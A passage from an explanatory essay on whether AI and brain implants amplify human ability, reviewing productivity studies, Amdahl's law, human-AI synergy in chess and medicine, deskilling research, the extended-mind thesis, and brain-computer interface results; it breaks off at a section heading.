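| Releases | 10% | 20% |

People might adopt a new tool just when they are about to get busy, which would exaggerate its effect. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who took up Docker, a popular tool without AI. Those developers' commits rose by 23% in the long run, compared with 109% for developers who took up interactive agents, so busyness probably explains only a small part of the gain in commits. It could explain a larger share of the gain in releases, which was much smaller.

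On four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern at 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. After firms introduced agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the number of tasks and features they completed did not change by a statistically significant amount, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. This doesn't rule out a small increase. Reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often, and the average time until a pull request was merged rose from 7 days to 10.5, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

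Studies differ on who gains most. Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers, while He and colleagues found no significant differences between junior and senior engineers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research by Daniotti and colleagues, who put the overall productivity gain at 3.6% by the end of 2024 and found all of it among experienced programmers. The studies covered different tools and dates and measured output differently, so their results may conflict less than they seem to.

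### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one step of a job leaves the other steps as slow as before. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about computers that divide work among several processors. If a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose writing code takes half of a ten-hour job and AI makes it ten times faster. The coding now takes half an hour and the rest still takes five hours, so the job takes 5.5 hours and goes about 1.8 times faster. Even if the coding took no time at all, the job would go only twice as fast. The same arithmetic capped Licklider's gain at a little under seven times.

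The law can roughly reproduce the figures from GitHub. Commits rose to 2.8 times their earlier level and releases to 1.3 times. That is what would happen if the work that AI sped up made up about 36% of the work behind a release. (This is only a rough fit, since developers may also have started to save their work in smaller pieces.)

Amdahl's law also assumes that people can spend the time they save on the slower steps. Someone working alone can do this, but in a company the people who write code may not be the ones who review it. If the programmers write twice as much and the reviewers check no faster, the company finishes no more than before and the queue of unreviewed code grows. Companies can move people into reviewing, and Chen and Stratton found that the share of employees who review code rose by 14%. Companies can also automate the review, as the one in He and colleagues' study largely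 did. That lets them finish more, but fewer people understand the code.

Demirer and colleagues estimate how far extra AI output can make up for limited human effort. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as one becomes easier to replace with the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs count equally and human effort stays constant, doubling the AI's output raises the joint result by 21%, and a tenfold increase raises it by 26%. Further increases add almost nothing. Software goes through several stages that combine AI output with human effort in this way, and some of the gain is lost at each.

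Gusev (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of coding agents a topic in theoretical research and told them to keep making correct and useful progress. The agents produced results faster than people could review them, and Gusev estimates that a full review would take months. The demonstration had no comparison group, and until somebody has checked the results, it is hard to know how much research the agents have done.

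### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI has less to speed up in laboratory work, because people still have to handle the equipment and wait for cells to grow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the Internet, and the other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

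Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

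The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps, so completion rates alone may understate how much the AI helped. But the models' suggestions of genetic sequences and materials for molecular cloning were often wrong, and beginners would have struggled to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Newer models might make fewer of these mistakes, but people would still have to wait just as long for cells to grow.

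Researchers have also measured gains in law, consulting, customer support and writing. According to Demirer and colleagues, most estimates across fields fall between 15% and 50%. But these estimates mainly concern early chatbots and autocomplete, so they are a poor guide to what a lawyer or consultant could do with the agents of 2026.

### What people think they gain

The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

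METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Respondents also estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3 times a year earlier, when developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so some of them may have been right.

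People can accurately report that AI makes them faster even when they produce less of value. Suppose someone spends six hours of an eight-hour day on their usual work at their usual speed, and two hours using AI to make charts that would have taken twenty hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 26 hours without AI, so they can truthfully claim to be more than three times as fast. But if nobody needs the charts, they have done a quarter less useful work than if they had spent the whole day on their usual work.

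METR (2026) estimated time savings from records instead of people's memories. It used a language model to judge how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken people without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The choice of tasks also affects these estimates, because the transcripts cover only tasks on which people chose to use AI, some of which they might never have done by hand.

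Some respondents to the survey probably exaggerated. METR looked closely at seven who had claimed gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and keen users may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

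Experience can correct these beliefs. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less as the weeks went by, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

### Does the faster work produce the next tools?

AI models are software, and the people who build them use AI to write code. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), at least 17% of recent pull requests in the public AI projects of 224 organisations contain traceable AI-written code. The true share is probably higher, since much use of AI leaves no trace.

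METR's fixed research task is closer to the feedback loop than anything else measured here, because making training code run faster is part of building AI models. If all the work of building a new model sped up as much as that task, k would be about 1.8 for that step between models. If only half of the work did, k would be about 1.29 by Amdahl's law. With that lower k, the simple model of the cycle has development times shrinking by about 7% per generation if each improvement is 20% harder than the last, and growing slightly if each is 30% harder. The outcome depends heavily on how much of the work speeds up, which a trial on one task cannot measure.

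Kwa (2026) used the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge to argue that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. By November, METR had examined the company directly and found that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, the newspaper reported, while staff with the best internal model put their own gain at about 12 times.

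How soon people benefit from a new tool also matters. In He and colleagues' study, the gain reached twofold only after about nine months. This may be because people had to learn to use AI well, but the models also improved over the same months. Demirer and colleagues followed people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, and saw their gains level off and then rise sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. They attribute the rise mostly to the better model.

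If they are right, a new model can speed up its users almost at once. If people instead need nine months to learn each generation of tools, learning adds a fixed delay to every cycle. At k = 1.5, the 17 or so cycles needed for a thousandfold gain would then take nearly 13 years, even if building the tools took no time.

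## Does the person still add anything to the machine?

The productivity studies compared people who had AI with people who did not. This can show that AI helps people, but not that people improve on what the AI would do alone. If they don't, the gain comes from the machine, and so will any later gain that builds on it.

### Augmentation and synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, separate two results that people often confuse. *Human augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. *Human-AI synergy* means that the pair does better than the person alone and better than the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, write these as differences in performance, P, where H is the human and A is the AI:

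augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows how much augmentation and synergy can differ. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's advice, so augmentation was 14 points. But the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so synergy was minus 4 points. In the same experiment, people who identified birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with an AI that was right 73% of the time, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points.

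In principle, a person working with an AI never has to do worse than the AI alone, because the person can always accept the AI's answer. Synergy is negative when people overrule the AI when it is right, or when involving them takes more time than the task allows.

### Freestyle chess

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together on a task that machines came to do better. When Vinge proposed mixed teams in 1993, programs could already beat almost all human players. He hoped such teams would stimulate IA research, as computer entries in tournaments had stimulated AI research. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue a year earlier, introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, or *engine*.

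Eight online "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were a bigger test. They allowed any kind of help, and human-computer teams became known as *centaurs*. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament with three ordinary computers and four commercial engines. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they were rated 1685 and 1398 and beat teams whose grandmasters were rated about 1,000 points higher. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that a grandmaster with a lesser computer outclassed the one remaining machine playing without human help.

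Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer. He added, in a passage quoted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), that such a team could even beat a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The amateurs' skill was in getting their computers to look deeply at the right positions.

Computers playing alone soon came closer to matching centaurs. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reported that a computer with 32 processors, playing on its own, came first among 112 entrants in a qualifier for the sixth tournament, in 2007. It came sixth in the final, which the engine programmer Vasik Rajlich won with his wife, the chess master Iweta Rajlich. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, a centaur won each of the eight tournaments.

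The quality of the moves supports the centaurs less clearly. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, used a later engine to judge 850 freestyle performances from those years and 849 by computers alone. Freestyle teams accounted for 85 of the top 100 performances by the share of moves that matched the later engine's choice, but they fell slightly short of the computers by average error per move. Many of the best computer performances came from matches that allowed more time per move, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the teams.

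### When human help stopped mattering

The mathematician Timothy Chow thought that advanced chess had failed to catch on because the human's contribution kept shrinking (*AI in Chess/Kasparov*, 2010). The best direct test came in 2014, in a tournament where 30 invited players could choose before each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led the games between the two groups by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses (Nickel, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014).

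That is an advantage of about 40 rating points, compared with the 1,000 that separated the amateurs of 2005 from some of their opponents. Part of it may be luck, since by a rough calculation two equally strong sides would produce a gap at least this large about one time in fifteen. Centaurs also played white, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. Against one privately developed engine on powerful hardware, they won four games, lost four and drew 22.

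According to Nickel, people still helped by comparing engines that disagreed, choosing openings that suited them, and exploiting the known weaknesses of an opponent's engine. But they also made slips, and an engine playing alone could use all of its opponent's thinking time to prepare a reply. In one game a centaur settled for a draw because several engines rated the alternative move as roughly equal. That move would have won through a rook sacrifice that paid off only about ten moves later. In a later test, Stockfish, one of the leading engines, found the move after three minutes, while another engine needed well over an hour to rate it as strong. A person who suspected the move was good could have had the engines analyze it further, but this player trusted their ratings.

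Molina, who played in the tournament, thought reports had overlooked how much blunders affected the results (*Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, 2014). Some people missed games. The final score between centaurs and engines therefore measures reliability as well as chess judgement.

In a 2017 tournament, an entry not labelled as a centaur led the best labelled centaur by half a point after 12 games, according to the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. The labels were not entirely reliable and half a point is a small lead, but the table doesn't suggest that centaurs still had a clear advantage.

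It has since become hard to tell whether a person adds anything, because strong engines make so few mistakes that most games end in draws. The change over decades is visible in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an article by a veteran of the discipline, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship by three points. In the 32nd, according to a commenter in a US Chess forum thread, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games. If perfect play leads to a draw, a person has almost nothing left to add, and we cannot learn from chess whether a person would have helped on a harder problem.

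The chess record therefore gives no exact date when human help stopped mattering. It clearly mattered until 2008 and gave a small and doubtful advantage in 2014, and any benefit has been hard to detect since. People remained useful for at least a decade after a machine beat the world champion. This period might be much shorter in other fields, since AI now improves faster than chess engines did.

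### What the person's skill became

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) studied 112 players who had competed in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. In engine tournaments the program plays alone, but a person selects and tunes it. In ordinary chess, a player whose rating was 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win a game. In centaur chess, the player's own rating had no detectable effect on the chance of winning. This is unsurprising, since the players were rated a little over 1800 on average and used engines rated 3155.

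Skill at working with engines replaced it. Some people were consistently better at this than others, and the ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their skill at chess. This is good evidence that the person still affected the result. But because both sides in a centaur game had engines, the study cannot show that a centaur would have beaten an engine playing alone.

Programs may take over even the new skill. In early centaur chess, people often had to choose between programs that gave conflicting advice. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that choosing between engines became useful again once engines worked differently from one another, but that a program now makes the choice.

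Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this choice to see how much a weaker partner could contribute. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players of about 1900 strength, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between them. In the test where the partners were of similar strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 against a fixed opponent (where 1 means winning every game) and Leela alone scored 0.35. The team scored about 0.50 with a strong chess engine as manager, and 0.54 with a manager trained only to recognise which partner does better in which positions.

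Making the expert manager much stronger hardly helped, probably because it rated moves by how well it could follow them up itself, and the weaker players could not follow them up as well. To estimate how much the team could gain, the researchers built an "oracle" that simulated the rest of the game, including the opponent's replies, and with it the team scored 0.80. No real manager could have that information, but the result shows that the partners had complementary strengths.

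The researchers then gave Maia stronger partners. With a moderately stronger Leela, both managers still achieved some synergy. With the two strongest versions, neither did, although the oracle's results showed that considerable synergy was still possible. The oracle chose Maia's moves only rarely. So the weaker partner may still have a few valuable contributions to make even when no one can tell which ones they are.

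### Experiments outside chess

Vaccaro and colleagues' review covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the spread of scores. On average, human-AI pairs did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

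The average combines very different cases. Pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This would explain why people improved the results with the birds but worsened them with the hotel reviews. The pattern is discouraging for amplification because it implies that pairs tend to lose their advantage as AI overtakes people.

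Synergy also varied with the kind of task. It was negative when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though the interval for creative tasks included zero (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from creative work. One likely reason for the difference is that creative work divides more easily, so a person can supply the idea and the AI the routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

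Explaining the AI's advice or stating its confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive but too uncertain to be of much use.

These figures probably understate what pairs can do. The review included only tasks that a person and an AI could each do alone, which excludes work that only a pair can do. Also, when the two partners are about equally good, the better of their scores in a small experiment is partly luck, so it is too high a standard for judging the pair. On the other hand, most of the experiments used AI far weaker than today's.

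### Doctors and forecasters

In most later trials, doctors did better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, designed an AI that compared its diagnosis with the clinician's and discussed the differences. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% without the AI. The AI alone scored 90%, but the trial, with 70 clinicians, was too small to establish that the pairs were worse.

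Written cases favour the AI, because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, tested language models with ordinary people describing the problem themselves. Models that received the full case named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, which was no better than people without them. People using the AI did far worse than the AI alone, but the AI alone had been given a prepared case, which a patient at home can't supply.

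Synergy is easier to find when nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI. In *Human-AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) used a formula to combine diagnoses that doctors and language models had made independently. The combinations were more accurate than groups of doctors or groups of models, because doctors and models made different mistakes. The doctors' knowledge still added something, although none of them worked with an AI.

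*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) found that people who could consult a strong language model made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than people with a weaker one. This is evidence of augmentation, but *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) is a better source on synergy. It scored forecasts by their average squared error, so lower is better. A crowd of human forecasters scored 0.149, an AI system 0.179, and a weighted average of the two 0.146. The combination was only slightly more accurate than the crowd alone, and the crowd was still more accurate than the AI.

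### Skill without the tool

AI can also make people more capable by teaching them something they keep when it is switched off. Early chess computers did this. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) compared players who gained access to them at different times, and found that the computers improved people's play by standing in for scarce human opponents. The players did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes, because the computers did not make them. Ciancarini and Pareschi report that, more recently, Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved related positions better than before. In this case the ideas came from the machine, though four people are too few to show how much such teaching could achieve.

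Unlike a chess player facing a computer, a student using a chatbot can leave the thinking to it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher in mathematics practice than those without one, but 17% lower in the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did no clear harm in the exam. The trial covered only four sessions at one school, with an exam straight after each, so it is weak evidence about the effects over a whole school career.

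*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and were not significantly faster. People who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz was also given the same day, so it didn't measure how well people would work with the library later.

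Experts can lose skills as well. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% in the three months after it. The comparison was not randomised, and the doctors did many more examinations in the second period, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

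None of these studies lasted long enough to show permanent harm. But they matter for amplification because people need skill to notice when the AI is wrong. If AI improves while its users get worse at the task, both changes make it rarer for a person to add anything.

### The extended mind

One could object that testing people without their tools is unfair. Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) gave this objection a philosophical basis in *The Extended Mind*. They argued that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if people would readily call it thinking inside the head.

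Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They did not think every reference book holds its owner's beliefs in this way. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they were less sure this condition was necessary.

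Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a tool can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. But if Clark and Chalmers are right, an AI assistant on a phone might meet the conditions of availability and easy access. An endoscopist working without AI would then be missing part of their mind, and the Polish study would have measured something like a temporary injury. A chess player rated 1800 who has an engine rated 3155 would really be a superhuman player.

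The trust condition is a problem for synergy, however. Otto does not check his notebook against his own judgement, and could not if he tried. To improve on an AI's answers, a person has to reject some of them. An assistant that someone trusts as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook can make the extended person very capable, but the person's brain adds nothing on the questions the assistant answers. Unlike the notebook, an AI also produces conclusions that its user has never considered, so it may fail the condition of earlier acceptance.

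More importantly, the thesis changes who gets credit for the results but leaves the measured results the same. The chess player's extended mind still plays no better than the engine alone. Similarly, a researcher who uses AI to design the next generation of AI helps drive the cycle only if the two together design better AI than the AI could alone. If they don't, the extended researcher may still be growing more intelligent, but the cycle would run at least as fast without the researcher.

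People might still contribute by choosing which problems to work on, though this is hard to score because there is often no correct answer to compare with. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, but in research somebody has to decide what is worth finding out. A person could remain essential to that decision even after they stop adding anything to the work that follows. That would give people control over the direction of research without making it faster.

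## Can a brain implant make its user more intelligent?

People who work with AI mostly type their requests and read the replies. Some advocates of amplification think this exchange is too slow, and that a direct link between brain and computer would make people much better partners for AI. They may be right if people think far faster than they can type or speak, but a faster link would make much less difference if thinking itself is the slow part.

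So far, brain-computer interfaces have mainly given paralysed people back abilities that most other people already have.

### How an interface works

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, or *spikes*. An interface that controls a computer turns spikes into commands in four steps:

1. Electrodes pick up the voltage around them. Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2016, uses a robot to sew fine threads of electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, as Vance describes in *The Merge*.
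2. A chip finds the spikes in the recording and uses their shapes to tell neighbouring neurons apart. According to Social Capital, an investment firm, Neuralink's chip then sends out only small packets of data about the spikes, because transmitting the whole recording would take too much time and power.
3. A program called a *decoder* works out what the user is trying to do. It learns this during about 20 minutes of calibration, in which the user imagines particular movements while the program finds the patterns of spikes that go with them.
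4. The computer moves the cursor, types the letter or speaks the word.

Speech takes more decoding. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder estimates which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. Its sentences are fluent even when they are wrong. The man rated one such sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as mostly correct.

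Interfaces can also write signals into the brain. An electrode passes a small current, and the neurons near it fire. If those neurons normally respond to touch, the user feels something. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which artificial touch improved a person's control of a robotic arm. According to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, speech implants don't yet stimulate the brain, so their users have to read or hear the result. Conveying an idea such as a theorem would be much harder than conveying a touch, because researchers know roughly which neurons respond to a touch on the hand but don't know which ones to stimulate for an idea.

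### Bits per second

Engineers compare interfaces by their information rate. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives the general definition, which comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon:

R = [U(X) − U(X|Y)] / t

Here U(X) is the uncertainty about the user's message X before the computer receives the signal Y, U(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward, and t is the time in seconds.

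In a common cursor test, the user clicks on whichever square lights up in a grid of N squares. The usual formula for the score is:

B = log2(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / t

The score depends on the grid as well as the user. On a six-by-six grid, N is 36 and log2(35) is about 5.13, so someone who makes 36 correct clicks and 2 wrong ones in a minute scores 5.13 × 34 / 60, or about 2.9 bits per second. To score 10 on this grid, the user would need about two correct clicks every second. On a grid of 900 squares, about one per second would be enough, provided the user could hit such small targets.

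Studies of computer mice often use a different measure, based on the size and distance of the targets. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for an ordinary mouse and less than 0.5 for a headband that requires no surgery. Neuralink reports 8 to 10 bits per second for a mouse on its own test. A company's device can therefore look better or worse depending on which mouse figure it is compared with.

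### The best results in people

In a 2017 Stanford study, three people with implants controlled a cursor at 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Several Neuralink participants have since reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the range of a mouse user, and one, Nick, exceeded 10 within his first week, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a compilation of the company's publications. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a paralysed person can now move a cursor about as well as someone with a working hand.

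Writing and speech have improved too. The table shows four results, each from one participant. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* gives the error rates for the two 2023 systems.

| Method | Words per minute | Errors | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted handwriting (2021) | about 18 | 5.9% of characters, about 1% with autocorrect | 192 |
| Attempted speech, electrodes in the brain (2023) | 62 | 23.8% of words | 128 |
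| Attempted speech, electrodes on the brain's surface (2023) | 78 | 25% of words, from a vocabulary of 1,024 | 253 |
| Attempted speech (2026) | 56 in daily use | 0.8% of words in a copying test | 256 |

*The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* gives the handwriting speed as 90 words a minute, which appears to be a mistake for 90 characters. For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives speeds of 36 words a minute for smartphone typing and 160 for conversation.

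The 2026 result, from Card and colleagues' participant, is impressive mainly because he used the system at home without researchers present. Over nearly two years, he used it for more than 3,800 hours, communicated almost two million words and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes each day to set it up.

However, his speed and accuracy figures come from different conditions. In regular tests, the decoder got more than 99% of words right when he voiced them at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5% when he mouthed them silently at about 50 words a minute. At home, where he set his own pace, he rated 53% of sentences as completely right, corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly right.

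He could also move a cursor at 2.9 bits per second by imagining hand movements, although his electrodes were in the area that controls speech. This supports Vinge's 1993 suggestion that a link with a low data rate might not need precisely placed electrodes, because people are good at learning to use whatever connection they have. In this case, some of the success is due to the decoder, which also learns.

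### What the companies have shown

Neuralink had 21 people in its trials by January 2026, up from 12 the previous September, according to Reuters. Participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Electrode threads pulled back from the brain of the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, leaving perhaps 10 to 15% of his implant working, and only 39% of the second recipient's electrodes worked. Neuralink says it changed its methods and got better signals in 18 of the next 20 people, and that the device has caused no serious harm. No health authority has approved the device for general use.

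The company's speech trial is at an earlier stage. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how the trial's decoder learned from a participant with ALS, who first spoke sentences aloud, then mouthed them and finally only imagined saying them. Neuralink aims for 140 words a minute. It also plans to increase the electrodes from about 1,000 to 3,000, and Musk promised a version with three times the capability in 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In January, Musk said the company was ready to test Blindsight, an implant meant to restore vision, as soon as regulators allowed it. By the end of October, the company had not published a date. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore enhancing healthy people once the technology has proved consistently safe.

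Paradromics, a company in Texas, gave its first long-term participant an implant in June 2026. The company announced that within months she was using the device to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren by phone. Paradromics' *Think Fast* also claims an information rate of more than 200 bits per second, over twenty times that of early Neuralink results. That rate comes from a test that decoded sounds played to sheep, so it shows how much the hardware can record from a brain but gives little evidence of how fast a person could communicate through it.

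Synchron, another American company, avoids opening the skull by passing electrodes through a vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. The operation is much less invasive, but the electrodes sit further from the neurons and pick up a blurrier signal. Paralysed people have used the device for simple commands, such as selecting items on a screen. Paradromics, a competitor, claims that its own device is orders of magnitude faster, but the comparison again relies on its test in sheep.

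Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, launched publicly in January 2026 with $250 million from investors. According to Rienzo's *Merge Labs* (2026), the company hopes to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive information by ultrasound, and avoid implants in brain tissue. If this worked, healthy people would have far less reason to refuse an interface, but the company had only plans when it launched.

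### The argument for a wider channel

People who argue for merging with machines usually start from the claim that brains and computers are both fast, but the fingers that connect them are slow. They argue that with a faster connection, the two could work almost as one mind. In October 2026, Musk forecast that within a few years Neuralink's users would communicate faster than the fastest human speech or typing.

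Vinge thought 100 bits per second would help stroke patients. Neuralink's best cursor users manage roughly a tenth of that, and some of them have been able to study or make art with it, so a useful medical aid needs much less than Vinge allowed for. The million bits per second he expected from a link through the optic nerve matter more to the argument for merging, because they would have to give the brain something the senses don't already provide.

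In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that brain implants would make their users more intelligent. The retina already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and the brain devotes a large, specialised area to interpreting them. More data would do little to speed up thinking unless the rest of the brain could keep pace. A device that upgraded nearly all of the brain to do so would amount to a human-level AI, which would work just as well without being implanted.

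He also thought that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from an ordinary computer, without surgery. The online reading group's notes *SRG 4* list health risks as another of his reasons for doubt. He cited a study of people with Parkinson's disease in which those with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal memory, fluency and attention. Those implants serve a different purpose from Neuralink's, so the study is a reason for caution but does not show what a communication implant would do.

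Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, two neuroscientists, later estimated how little of the incoming data people use. Jiang reports their finding that typing, movement, perception and memory tasks all run at about 10 bits per second. The senses, by contrast, gather about a billion. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that one eye has about six million cones, the cells that detect colour, and each produces about 270 bits per second, which comes to 1.6 billion. (Bostrom's figure is lower because the retina compresses the signal before sending it to the brain.)

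The estimate of 10 bits per second counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a key harder doesn't change the text, so it isn't counted. Someone who types 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, produces ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. By the same calculation, Card and colleagues' participant communicated at about 4.7 bits per second, and ordinary conversation runs at about 13.

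If people decide what to do next at roughly 10 bits per second, extra electrodes cannot raise that rate much. Zheng and Meister suggest, half jokingly, that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might be about as fast as making a phone call.

### Might the brain be faster inside?

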